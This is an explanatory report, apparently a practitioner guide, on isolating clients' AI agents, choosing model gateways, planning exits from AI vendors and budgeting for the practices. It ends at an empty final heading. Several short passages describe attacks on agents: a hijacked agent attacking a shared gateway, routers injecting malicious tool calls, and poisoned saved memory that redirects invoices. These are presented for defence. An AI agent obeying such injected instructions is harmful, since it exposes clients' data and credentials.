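LiteLLM's releases were poisoned in March and October 2026, but attackers have also exploited an ordinary bug in it. LiteLLM announced a flaw in how its gateway checks API keys that let attackers send commands to the gateway's database. SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* reports that attackers could use the flaw to read and change the database and take over the credentials the gateway manages. It was the second attack on LiteLLM in five weeks. The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, so a team that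 had gone back to a clean 1.82 release after the March attack was vulnerable to it.

A flaw like this weakens the separation between cells. Every cell must be able to reach a shared gateway, so a hijacked agent in the bakery's cell could attack the gateway and look for other clients' prompts and keys. Putting the gateway on a private network would block outsiders but not the bakery's agent.

Hosted gateways, which outside companies run, require even more trust. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a measurement of 428 such services, in which nine added malicious tool calls to the model's answers and 18 misused credentials that passed through them. An agent with shell access would run an added command. These were commodity services, so the rates probably do not apply to established vendors. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for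 Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) warns that an operator can also send requests to a cheaper model without telling the customer. The agency might then see its test results fall and blame the wrong vendor.

One proposed remedy is to run the gateway in a part of the processor that the operator cannot inspect. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the customer's software checks a cryptographic measurement of the gateway's code before sending anything. This guards against a dishonest operator but would not help a team that had approved a poisoned release, because the measurement would match.

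### An adapter, direct connections or a gateway for each client

The agency can avoid a shared gateway in three ways.

The agency could write a thin adapter, a small module that translates between the agency's interface and each vendor's. The adapter runs inside each cell and adds little outside code. The agency has to update it when a vendor changes its interface. The adapter also has to pass errors back to the model clearly, since poor error handling caused many of the failed runs in OpenHands and PI.

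Alternatively, an agency could use an agent framework that connects directly to two vendors. After the March attack, CrewAI, one such framework, published instructions for removing LiteLLM, citing fewer packages and better speed. CrewAI has built-in connections to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Azure, AWS Bedrock and Snowflake Cortex, and uses LiteLLM for every other provider. An agency that needs only two of these six can do without the gateway. However, the vendors' connection kits are also packages that attackers can poison.

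The third choice is a separate gateway for each client. This keeps the convenience of a gateway and limits what an attack on one can reach, but the agency then has 20 gateways to patch.

| Design | How the agency changes models | What a hijacked agent in one cell could reach by attacking it | What a malicious release could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gateway for all clients | One line in one file | Every client's prompts and the provider keys | All 20 clients |
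| A gateway for each client | One line for each client, by script | That client's prompts and keys | Clients whose gateway the agency has updated |
| Direct connections to two vendors | A setting in each cell | Nothing beyond its own cell | Cells rebuilt with the bad release |
| Thin adapter | A setting in each cell | Nothing beyond its own cell | Cells rebuilt with a bad release of a package the adapter uses |

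The best argument for keeping a gateway is that access rules, such as the block on outbound traffic, have to sit outside the agent's own process. Traefik's *When Every File is an Attack Vector* (2026) makes this point. Traefik sells gateways, but the point is sound, and rules in an adapter inside the cell would not meet this requirement. A credential proxy for each client solves most of the problem and can be much simpler than a gateway because it does not have to translate between vendors.

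For an agency that needs two model vendors, the thin adapter with a credential proxy for each client is probably the best choice. Direct connections are a reasonable alternative if the agency's framework already has them. A gateway for each client makes sense if clients insist on many different models.

No interface helps if one event removes both vendors. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, and the engineer at Tech Trenches notes that two American vendors answer to the same Commerce Department. The agency could also evaluate a third model, one whose files it can download and run on a rented server. This model may score lower than either vendor's, but the agency would know by how much before having to use it.

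## Planning an exit from a vendor or platform

The US government order that took Claude Fable 5 out of service reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, three days after customers got the model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected security partners had. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company closed both models to everybody because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. AI Central's *Grounded* reports that programs calling either model were getting errors by 9:59 p.m.

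The government acted because of a reported way around the model's safeguards, which customers could not have foreseen. If the agency had moved its 20 clients to Fable 5 on the Thursday, all their agents would have stopped on the Friday evening. Anthropic's other models kept working. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day.

### What a team needed that night

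The error messages pointed to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, but each customer's software had to switch to it. A program that treated every error as a temporary overload would have kept resending the same request.

The agency would first have needed a list of every place that called the model. A guide for companies from The National Law Review suggests checking model names, aliases (labels such as "newest" that point to whichever model is current), routing rules and fallback settings, and looking for tools that call the model indirectly. At the agency, a search for "Fable" would find the email agents' setting but miss a report job that uses an alias. It would also miss a remote MCP server whose operator had built it on Fable 5. A fallback setting can also point to the withdrawn model, and nobody would notice until the main model failed.

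The agency would also have needed a fallback model it had already tested. With its evaluation set and a recent score for Opus 4.8, it could have changed one setting in each cell that evening and known roughly how much quality it would lose. Without them, it would have had to choose between leaving customers' emails unanswered and sending replies from an untested model.

Switching to Opus 4.8, another model from the same vendor, was enough this time because the order named only two models. Opus 4.8 used the same keys, request format and network address, and no new company received client data. Buying Fable 5 through a second cloud company would not have helped. Anthropic restored its own services first and promised access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's platform "as quickly as possible".

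When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and those requests then go to Opus 4.8. A team moving back should have rerun its evaluation set. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity to the government, which a client with strict confidentiality rules might want to know.

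The right fallback depends on how much disappears at once:

| What the agency loses | Another model from the same vendor | A model from another vendor | A downloaded model on a rented server |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Works | Works | Works, probably less well |
| The whole vendor, through a breach, a ban or a suspended account | Fails | Works | Works, probably less well |
| Every American vendor | Fails | Works only if the vendor is outside the United States | Works if the server is outside the United States too |

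### Seven months to leave at the Pentagon

Four months earlier, on 27 February 2026, President Trump had ordered a much broader exit, telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Ma (2026) reports in *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* that the Pentagon got six months to phase them out. Switching to another Claude model would not have helped, because the order covered the whole company.

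Some civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that it was switching Claude off the same day and kept its users' history, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. The State Department also moved its internal chatbot quickly, but to OpenAI's older GPT-4.1. After the switch, the chatbot's information ran only to May 2024, according to TechRadar. The Treasury, NASA and two other agencies told FedScoop that they had stopped or planned to stop using Anthropic's technology.

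The Pentagon took just over seven months to stop using Claude, which its staff had built into their work, most deeply through Maven, an intelligence and targeting platform run by the software company Palantir. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that installing a different model was simple. The process was slow because each connection had to be removed separately and any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) quotes a government contractor who estimated that certifying a new system would take 12 to 18 months. In the meantime, some staff searched large datasets by hand in Excel.

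Staff also made the switch harder. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, warned in Scientific American that operators who had learned to spot Claude's mistakes would keep looking for those while the new model made different ones. Air Force Times reports that developers resented losing agents they had built, and that one federal technology chief planned to move slowly in the hope of a settlement. The Pentagon also allowed exemptions beyond the six-month ramp-down for critical work with no alternative, provided the unit submitted a plan for limiting the risk, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

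*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September, after the deadline had passed, a senior official said the move was about 90% complete and called it a mistake to have relied on a single model from any company. The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. It is uncertain when Maven last used Claude. The official said Maven's work had moved months earlier, but people who spoke to the BBC said that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the department was still using Claude in late September, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The official had a reason to report progress, and the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous.

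The exit did not last for many civilian agencies. A court paused the president's order on 26 March, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for the government, restored access to Anthropic's models. By late October the GSA was offering agencies a 40% discount on Claude, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026). An agency that had deleted its prompts and settings in March would have had to write them again. An exit plan should therefore save the old configuration, without its keys, until the team is sure it will not go back.

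The Pentagon's timetable is a poor guide for a small business because of its security approvals, but companies also find replacing a model slow. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Among those whose company had replaced the model in a live system within the past year, 70% said it took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, 36% said it took more than a month, and only 13% found it almost effortless. The survey covered both voluntary and forced changes. It had no question about whether the companies had prepared, so it cannot show how much preparation helps.

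Executives tend to expect an easier exit. Pipeline's *Zapier Survey Finds Nearly 3 in 4 Enterprises Would Face Disruption* reports that 89% of 542 American executives thought they could change AI vendors within a month. Of those who had tried, 58% said the attempt had failed or had been harder than expected. Zapier sells software that connects to many vendors, so it gains if companies worry about depending on one, but the VentureBeat figures support the same conclusion.

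### A year's notice for the Assistants API

OpenAI gave much longer notice when it retired its Assistants API, which stored an agent's instructions, conversation histories and files on OpenAI's servers. In August 2025 it set the shutdown for 26 August 2026 and published a guide to the replacement, the Responses API.

The guide mapped each old part to a new one. An assistant, which combined a model with instructions and tools, became a stored prompt. A thread, which held one conversation, became a "conversation" object. OpenAI offered no tool to convert threads automatically. It advised developers to start new conversations in the new format and copy old ones over as needed.

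A team that kept its own copy of each conversation could do that at its own pace. A team whose only copy was on OpenAI's servers had to write an export program and run it before the deadline. Stored prompts were also a poor long-term replacement, because OpenAI then set 30 November 2026 as their end date. A developer who finished the first move on the last possible day would have had about three months before stored prompts ended too. When a vendor retires a feature and suggests a replacement, it is worth checking whether the team can keep its own copy of what the replacement stores, just as with the original.

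Long notice helps only if the customer starts preparing early. Agencies had known for a year that Anthropic's offer of Claude for $1 would expire, and the government had extended it by a month. In October, HHS still announced that it would give Anthropic a contract without competition, saying that only Claude could meet its needs. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* quotes the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, who reads this as an admission of dependence. In FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions*, a contracts lawyer points out that HHS's claim is hard to accept because the department had done without Claude in the spring.

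### What goes into an exit plan

An exit plan should be short enough to follow at night and specific enough that somebody other than its writer can carry it out. The agency needs one for each vendor whose loss would stop its work. This is what it might write for its model vendor:

| Part | The agency's entry |
|---|---|
| Triggers | Planned exit: a retirement notice, or new terms that a client cannot accept. Emergency exit: a credible report of a breach, a suspended account, or an hour of errors from every model. The person on call may start an emergency exit without asking anyone. |
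| Inventory | Every cell setting, scheduled job, tool server and laptop that calls the vendor, with the data and keys the vendor holds |
| Export formats | Prompts and test cases as text files, client records as CSV, conversations as JSON, and the date somebody last restored them |
| Substitute | An older model from the same vendor if one model goes, and a tested model from another vendor if all of them go, with the latest scores for each |
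| Order of clients | The invented test client, then two low-risk clients, then the rest, with the accountancy practice last |
| Time limit | Six weeks for a planned exit, four hours for an emergency |
| Deletion and revocation | Where to cancel each key and token, how long the vendor keeps data, and whom to ask for written confirmation of deletion |
| Rehearsal | Every six months, with the measured time and a list of what broke |

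The agency should keep the plan somewhere other than the vendor's platform, along with the logins it needs to carry it out.

Agreeing in advance on what will trigger an exit matters because people put off leaving. An agency whose vendor may be leaking client data cannot wait, unlike a federal technology chief who hopes for a settlement. If the substitute is ready, responding to a false alarm takes an evening's work.

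The inventory has to include other companies' products that use the vendor. An expert quoted in The Star about the Anthropic ban said most suppliers would find it very hard to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain. The National Law Review's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* advised contractors to start with a list covering subcontracts and commercial work as well as federal contracts. The agency can ask the operators of its remote MCP servers which models they use and record the answers with a date.

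An export can open without errors and still be incomplete. The team should load it into an empty system, compare the number of records with the original, and open a few old conversations to check that attachments and dates are intact. Michael Garland, a procurement lawyer, says that text, chats and documents move easily, while fine-tuned models, embeddings and custom agents are tied to the vendor's infrastructure. This distinction is useful but slightly overstates the difficulty of leaving, because a team can rebuild embeddings and custom agents from originals it has kept. It cannot recover work that exists only inside the vendor's product.

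The time limit should be based on the total time the steps take. If changing and checking one cell by hand takes 10 minutes, 20 cells take 3 hours and 20 minutes, which leaves 40 minutes of the four-hour limit for everything else. The plan should therefore include a script that changes all the cells and a test of that script.

Deletion comes last in a planned exit, after the new system has worked for a week or so and someone has restored the exported data. Some vendors keep data for a fixed time whatever the customer wants. Anthropic, for example, required 30 days' retention for Fable 5, so data sent on 12 June could have stayed with the company until about 12 July. The agency has to tell its clients about this before it promises them a deletion date. The agency also has to cancel every token from the client's side, since ending the contract may not do so.

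To rehearse the exit, the agency can remove the vendor's address from the egress allowlist of the test client's cell and see what stops working. This would quickly expose a forgotten job or a backup setting that points to the same vendor, but not a remote MCP server that calls the vendor from its own network, so the written inventory is still necessary. Once a year, the agency could run a real low-risk client on the substitute for a day, if the client's contract allows it.

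### When the vendor has been breached

In a planned exit, the agency can rely on the vendor's cooperation while it exports its data, compares old and new results, and then closes the account. After a breach, the order of work changes because an attacker may control the vendor's tools.

1. The agency cancels the vendor's tokens from the clients' side, revokes its own keys and blocks the vendor's address in every cell. All 20 clients go at once, because a gradual move would leave some exposed.
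2. It starts the substitute from its own copies of prompts, settings and records. Clients whose customers are waiting for answers come back first.
3. It saves its logs and asks the vendor to preserve the records of the agency's account. A deletion request at this stage could destroy the evidence of what the thieves took.
4. It decides whether it needs anything that only the vendor has.
5. It tells the clients what the vendor held for them, even if it does not yet know whether anyone copied it.

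An export from a breached platform may be incomplete or altered. An attacker could have added instructions to an agent's saved memory, such as copying invoices to a new address, and an agency that imported the memory would carry the attack into its new system. Somebody also has to install the export program, perhaps on a laptop with access to all 20 clients. Even a browser login may create a new session that the attacker can use.

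If the agency needs the vendor's copy, it should download it with a temporary account from a disposable machine that holds no other credentials. It should accept only plain data, not scripts, installers or ready-made agents. It can then compare the export with its own last good copy and have a person read the differences, especially in instructions and memory. Stock levels and orders are easier to check because the client's shop has the originals.

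The last clean backup may be older than the agency expects. At Salesloft, about five months passed between the first break-in and the thefts, so a team that kept only last week's backup would have had no copy from before the break-in. Keeping monthly backups for a year would solve this, but it also means storing personal data for longer, so the agency should encrypt the backups and include only what a restart requires.

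The agency also cannot count on being able to export anything after a breach. The vendor may sensibly switch off exports for all customers while it investigates, leaving them with only what they had already saved.

### European rules on leaving a cloud service

The EU's Data Act, Regulation 2023/2854, gives customers in the European Union some legal help with a planned exit. It has applied since 12 September 2025 and covers "data processing services", meaning cloud services that provide computing on demand. It binds providers that serve customers in the EU, wherever the provider is based. The definition includes infrastructure, platforms and software that customers use online, so it probably covers many hosted agent platforms and model services, but customers may need a lawyer to determine whether it covers a particular AI product.

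The contract must let the customer start switching after no more than two months' notice. The provider then has up to 30 days to complete the switch, and must keep the service running, give reasonable help and maintain security during that time. If the provider can show that 30 days is technically impossible, it can take up to seven months. The customer may extend the period once. Afterwards, the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve its data, and then the provider must erase it.

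A customer could ordinarily wait about three months between giving notice and completing the switch. The agency's six-week exit plan works only if its contract sets a shorter notice period, which the Act allows. The Act would not have helped on 12 June, because it regulates how customers leave and does not oblige a vendor to keep offering a model.

The Act also limits what providers charge for switching, including fees for moving data out. Until 12 January 2027 they may charge no more than the switch costs them, and from that date they may charge nothing. Customers may still owe penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, which the Act does not count as switching charges. A customer that uses two providers side by side may also have to pay the actual cost of moving data between them, so an agency that keeps a live standby could go on paying transfer fees after January 2027.

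The required export covers the customer's own input and output data but not the provider's trade secrets, so it would not normally include a vendor's model. Providers of basic infrastructure must help the customer reach comparable function elsewhere. Providers of other services have a weaker duty to offer open interfaces and export data in a common machine-readable format. Several of the rules, including the ban on charges, do not apply to services built largely for one customer.

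In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes in a package called the Digital Omnibus. For contracts dated 12 September 2025 or earlier, the changes would relax most of the switching rules for some customised services and for smaller providers, but switching charges would still end. A team with an older contract should check which version is in force before it relies on the deadlines. If the agency's hosted agents count as a data processing service, its EU clients could have the same switching rights against the agency.

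The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation 2022/2554, has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment companies, investment firms and other financial businesses in the EU. When an outside technology service supports a critical or important function, the firm must have an exit strategy that allows for the provider failing, a decline in service quality or the contract ending. It must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming its customers. It must also document its exit plan, test it sufficiently, review it periodically, identify alternatives, and arrange a transition period in the contract.

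| | Data Act | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Providers of cloud services to customers in the EU | Financial firms in the EU |
| Which services | Cloud services in general, with exceptions for custom-built and test versions | Technology services that support critical or important functions |
| Main duty | Let customers switch within set periods and, from 12 January 2027, without switching charges | Keep a tested plan for leaving the provider |

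DORA does not list ordinary accountancy practices, bakeries or agencies like this one. But if the agency ran an important function for an insurer, the insurer would have to plan for leaving the agency and would probably write its requirements into the contract. The agency could then reuse much of its own exit plan, since the insurer would ask for the same things the agency asks of its vendors.

### When to accept dependence on a vendor

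A team is locked in when leaving a vendor would cost too much or take too long for the team to do it when it needs to. Using a feature that only one vendor offers does not by itself lock a team in. A vendor's own agent framework may get better results from its models, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in Claude Code, and a small team that avoids every such feature ends up building and maintaining its own inferior versions.

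There are also reasons to change vendors rarely. In the VentureBeat survey, 45% of respondents whose company had replaced a model said that performance fell and they had to rework the application, or that they went back to the old model. Sudhanshu Bist of Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, told Marshall that he would probably keep the existing model in a production system. A standby vendor that already holds client data adds another place where thieves can steal it. A team can therefore sensibly settle on one vendor, provided it has tested how to leave.

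Companies that sell alternatives tend to argue for more independence. Stacklok's *How to thrive in a multi-model world* (2026) urges companies to own the context, tools, policies and knowledge around their models, and Stacklok sells software for that layer. Stacklok cites a finding by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that 37% of large American companies run five or more models. Box, which sells a product that works with many models, reports in *Change* (2026) that respondents to its survey used about 3.3 AI tools on average, against 2.3 model providers the year before. Both figures are weak evidence of whether a company could leave a vendor, because it may use each model or tool for a different job and have no substitute for any of them.

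The agency can estimate how much an exit plan is worth. If $p$ is the yearly chance of a forced exit, $L$ the loss for each day the agents are down, $T_0$ the days of stoppage without a plan and $T_1$ the days with one, the plan saves on average

$$p \cdot L \cdot (T_0 - T_1)$$

a year. Suppose a forced exit happens once in five years, each day costs the agency $800, and the plan cuts the stoppage from ten days to one. These are invented figures, and they give $0.2 \times 800 \times 9 = 1{,}440$ dollars a year. That would pay for a couple of days of work on the inventory, a tested substitute and two rehearsals. It would not pay for a complete second platform running all year. The estimate leaves out clients who cancel after a long stoppage, which for an agency with only 20 of them could be the larger loss.

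Low introductory prices can hide this cost. Garland compares the $1 AI deals with the Department of Veterans Affairs' Microsoft contract, worth $930 million a year, to show what accumulated dependence can lead to. The comparison is speculative because nobody knows what AI vendors will charge, but a customer who can leave can negotiate better when the price goes up. An agency can use a discount safely if it budgets for the full price and keeps its exit plan current.

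The agency can accept a vendor-specific feature when losing it would only make the agents slower or less convenient, or when the agency can rebuild it from its own files within the time limit. It should not let a vendor hold the only copy of a client's records or the only login to a client's account.

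## What the practices cost and which to adopt first

Adopting every practice would take the agency about five weeks of one person's work in the first year and about two and a half weeks in each later year. The agency would also spend roughly $670 a year on servers and model tests. The prices are vendors' 2026 list prices, before tax. The hours, the workload and the labour rate of $80 an hour are invented, so another team should substitute its own.

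### What 20 cells need from a server

At fleet's default limits, the 20 cells could together use 40 GB of memory. An agency that mistook this maximum for a requirement would probably rent a 64 GB server with dedicated processors, which costs $325.49 a month in *Price adjustment* (2026), the price list of the German hosting company Hetzner.

Cells usually use much less memory than their limits allow. In the *AgentCgroup* tests, a container running a coding agent used about 185 MB between tool calls. Running software tests or installing packages typically pushed it to between 500 MB and 2 GB, but only for a second or two at a time. An OpenClaw Gateway needs more than 185 MB at rest. OpenClaw's instructions for the hosting service Fly describe 512 MB as too small and recommend 2 GB. A reasonable guess for the agency is 1 GB per cell at rest, with bursts up to the 2 GB limit.

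The accountancy practice has its own server, so the other 19 cells would use about 19 GB at rest. A 32 GB server has room for about ten of them to burst at once. That many simultaneous bursts should be rare unless the agency schedules every client's monthly report for the same minute.

Email agents may use memory more steadily than coding agents. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that peak memory in coding tasks was two to four times the average, while agents that searched the web or answered questions from documents stayed within 1% of their average. However, the document agents kept a search index in memory the whole time and used as much as 99 GB. If the agency keeps an index in memory for a client, it has to count the whole index as memory that is always in use.

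For one shared OpenClaw system, DigitalOcean, another hosting company, suggests 8 GB of memory and four processors for 5 to 20 users. Hetzner rents a server of that size for $9.99 a month. Separate cells need a 32 GB server at $34.99 and a 4 GB one for the accountancy practice at $6.49, which adds $31.49 a month, about $378 a year. These servers are cheap because they share physical processors with Hetzner's other customers.

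The agency should check what server sizes it needs before ordering, because memory has become expensive. webhosting.today (2026) reports that contract prices for memory chips rose by 58% to 63% in one quarter of 2026. In June Hetzner raised the price of its 32 GB shared server by 32% and the price of its 32 GB server with dedicated processors by 120%. The new prices also apply to customers who resize an existing cloud server.

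### The agency's budget

The table counts only what the practices add to the cost of running the shared system. All the hours are estimates.

| Practice | Hours to set up | Hours a year | Purchases a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cell for each client | 40 | 0 | $378 | Two hours per client to create the cell, reconnect accounts and test |
| Updating and monitoring the cells | 8 | 52 | $0 | A script, then one extra hour a week |
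| Separate keys, credential proxies and egress allowlists | 24 | 12 | $0 | 15 minutes for each of 60 keys, and nine hours for the rest |
| Cooldown, lockfile and package mirror | 8 | 12 | $78 | A 4 GB server for the mirror |
| Monthly evaluation of a second model | 24 | 12 | $210 | 350 test cases |
| Exit plan with one full rehearsal a year | 8 | 8 | $0 | One working day for each |
| Total | 112 | 96 | $666 | |

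With labour at $80 an hour, the first year costs about $17,300 and each later year about $8,350. Spread over 20 clients, that is $72 per client per month in the first year and $35 after that. Labour makes up 92% of the cost in later years, so a cheaper server would hardly change it.

The evaluation figure assumes that each test case takes five model calls, which together send 20,000 tokens and return 1,000. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, so a case costs 5 cents and a run of 350 costs $17.50. With the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra, a run would cost $70, or $840 a year if run monthly. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a 50% discount for batch requests, but it is hard to use here because each step an agent takes depends on the result of the last one.

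Some of the set-up hours go on tedious work. In Trilogy AI's *The Need For a Multi-Gateway OpenClaw Setup*, an engineer describes splitting one Gateway, where 15 agents shared 14 secrets, into five. The manual part was visiting each service's website to create separate keys. The agency has 60 keys to replace, and some clients will have to create their own, which could take weeks of reminders.

Monitoring also takes more than checking a status page. Fleet's health check shows that a cell's Gateway responds, but OpenClaw warns that it does not show that every channel works. The bakery's cell could look healthy while its mailbox connection was down, so the agency's script should send a test message through each cell and check the reply.

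The exit plan called for a rehearsal every six months, but the budget covers one full rehearsal a year. The other can be the short test in which the agency blocks the vendor's address in the test client's cell. That test fits into the monthly hours.

The cells and their upkeep are the largest item, at about $8,400 in the first year. With the invented 2% yearly chance of a hijacking email at each client, cells reduce the expected number of exposed clients from 6.6 to 0.4 a year. They pay for themselves in the first year if each exposed client costs the agency more than about $1,350. If hostile emails succeed a tenth as often, the break-even cost rises to about $11,000. A breach that loses a good client could easily cost that much, but the case for cells is then less clear.

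### The arithmetic of adding a vendor

An agency that fears a breach at its vendor may want a second one. Let each vendor have an independent 5% chance of compromise in a year. If $k$ vendors divide $n$ clients equally, and each has a chance $p$ of compromise, the expected number of client exposures is

$$k \cdot p \cdot \frac{n}{k} = n\,p$$

The number of vendors cancels out. The chance of at least one incident is $1 - (1-p)^k$, which rises with every vendor.

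| Arrangement | Expected client exposures a year | Worst single incident | Chance that an incident exposes clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor serves all 20 clients | 1 | 20 clients | 5% |
| Two vendors serve 10 clients each | 1 | 10 clients | 9.75% |
| Two vendors both hold all 20 clients' data | 2 | 20 clients | 9.75% |
| One vendor serves all 20, with an empty standby | 1 | 20 clients | 5% |

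Dividing the clients between two vendors makes incidents smaller but more frequent. This is a good trade if the agency could survive losing 10 clients but not 20, but a poor one if most of the cost of a breach is fixed, such as fees for a lawyer and an investigator. With a fixed cost of $5,000 per incident, the second vendor adds $250 a year, and the agency also has to maintain two sets of prompts.

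Giving both vendors all the data doubles the expected exposures without making the worst incident smaller. (The expected number of different clients exposed is slightly lower, at 1.95, because both vendors might be breached in the same year.) Assuming that breaches are independent makes all the two-vendor arrangements look better than they are, since both vendors might install the same poisoned package.

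A standby should therefore hold no client data and no live credentials to client accounts until the agency needs it. Starting it from nothing takes longer, but with the earlier figures of one forced exit in five years and $800 lost per day, two extra hours of stoppage cost about $13 a year on average.

The monthly evaluation still needs a key to the standby model. The agency should give that key a low spending limit and use it only with invented customers and emails. A rehearsal with a real client breaks the rule for a day, so afterwards the agency should cancel any client key it used and ask the vendor to delete the data.

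A little-used standby account can also have rate limits that are too low. Anthropic sets rate limits by usage tier, starting with an entry-level tier, and an account that has only run 350 test cases a month may not be able to answer 20 clients' email. The agency should compare the standby's limits with its own usage in its busiest hour and ask for an increase before it needs one.

A second route to the same model is simpler to arrange. *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), Anthropic's rate card of 31 August, lists each of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 at the same worldwide price through Anthropic, AWS, Google and Microsoft. A dormant account with one of the cloud companies would add no premium to the list price. It would help if Anthropic suspended the agency's account, but not if the model were withdrawn, as Fable 5 was.

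### Where the practices conflict

Each extra cell is another copy to patch, and its settings can drift. Fleet's upgrade command handles one client at a time, so updating 20 cells means running it 20 times, by hand or with a script. The Trilogy engineer had written standard procedures to stop agents and people from making ad hoc changes to one Gateway, and had to rewrite them when it was split into five. The split also caused new faults. Each Gateway uses three network ports, so Gateways with neighbouring port numbers collided. A bot token that appeared twice in a settings file made the bot answer every message twice. Users had to pair their chat accounts again because the new Gateways had no record of the old approvals.

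Staggered updates add to the delay by keeping 18 clients on a vulnerable version for longer after a serious flaw becomes public. The agency can write a separate schedule in advance for urgent fixes, in which the last clients get the fix the next morning, or within the hour if attackers are already using the flaw.

A common interface to several models makes it easier to leave a vendor, but it can cost the agency more than that saves. Vendors charge less for text that a program sends repeatedly, but each stores it differently. Anthropic can keep it for five minutes or an hour, and OpenAI for 30 minutes or 12 hours. If the interface ignores these settings to stay simple, the agency may pay full price each time it sends the text.

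Each email agent task makes five calls, all sending the same 4,000 tokens of instructions. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, sending them five times costs 4 cents at the full price of $2 per million tokens. Storing them on the first call and reading them back on the next four costs 1.3 cents. With 20 tasks a day for each of 20 clients, the difference is about $320 a month, or more than $3,800 a year, which is nearly six times the agency's whole budget for servers and model tests. The adapter should therefore pass on each vendor's storage setting, even though that makes it slightly longer.

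*Captivitatea într-un ecosistem AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech.ro, adds that a common layer needs maintenance and may drop the features a company chose the product for. It suggests that for a small company, a good export, separate documentation and a regular test of an alternative may be worth more than a complicated architecture. Its example shows why few companies switch to save money. An imaginary firm spends €38,000, most of it on 400 hours of work, to cut its monthly bill by €2,000, and needs 19 months to recover the cost.

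Using separate accounts can mean losing volume discounts, which Anthropic negotiates case by case. The agency pays list price, so it has no discount to lose. But a firm that spends $50,000 a month with a 10% discount could lose up to $5,000 a month by dividing the work between two vendors. It can keep the discount by using one account with a separate key and spending limit for each client, but then a suspension of that account stops work for every client.

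### When a managed platform isolates clients better

On a managed platform, another company runs and patches the agents' machines. The agency's plan assumes that somebody always patches the kernel within days, even during holidays. If nobody does, 20 cells on an old kernel may protect clients less well than a good platform would.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity body, advises small businesses to stop hosting mail and files in their offices because few have the time and expertise to keep them secure. It has seen organisations of all sizes fail to keep up. The advice predates the agency's situation and concerns office servers, but patching a container host needs the same steady attention.

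Amazon's AgentCore runs each session in its own microVM, which is a stronger boundary than the agency's gVisor cells. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing* lists rates of $0.1276 per processor-hour and $0.0169 per gigabyte-hour, with no processor charge while an agent waits for a model. The agency's 12,000 tasks a month might each run for a minute, using ten seconds of processor time and 1 GB of memory. If AWS reclaims the idle memory two minutes after each task, AgentCore would cost about $14 a month, excluding storage, logs and network traffic. Anthropic's Managed Agents service costs $0.08 per running hour, or $16 a month for the same work. Both are cheaper than the agency's servers, which cost $41 a month, but the monthly saving is less than the cost of half an hour of labour.

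Managed platforms have weaknesses too. AWS advertises that AgentCore isolates user sessions, but the agency still has to make sure that the bakery's session cannot open the florist's records. Hardware isolation does not prevent this if every session uses the same login to a shared database. AgentCore can also manage credentials for outside services, but putting all 60 keys there would recreate the risk Composio's customers ran. The agency should also check whether the agent's program receives each key, because a hijacked agent could copy any key it receives.

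Platforms also differ in how hard they are to leave. AgentCore can run a customer's own container, so the agency could move the same image to another host. Managed Agents runs only on platforms that Anthropic operates, including one that customers buy through AWS. It does not run on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. Trilogy AI's *The Plumbing Wars* reports that Anthropic builds its service around its own models, while Microsoft accepts models from many vendors. An agency that used Managed Agents would lose both its model and its platform in a dispute with Anthropic.

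A middle option is for the team to keep its own agent framework while a cloud company runs the containers. Trilogy AI's *From Multi-Tier to Multi-Tenant* describes a system that gives each OpenClaw user a separate container on Amazon's Fargate service, with its own storage, secrets and web address. Amazon patches the underlying machines. The builder spent several weeks on it and had not yet solved failover, because a replacement Gateway starts without the conversation in progress. This could replace the agency's host for 20 clients, but building it would take several times the 40 hours budgeted for cells.

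A flaw in the agency's server or in the platform would expose all 20 clients, so the choice depends on whether the agency or the platform is more likely to lose control of its host. If the agency would realistically patch within a day, the difference in risk is probably small, and keeping its own cells makes leaving easier. If patching would take a month, the agency should use the platform, with its own credential proxy for each client if the platform allows one.

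### What three teams should adopt first

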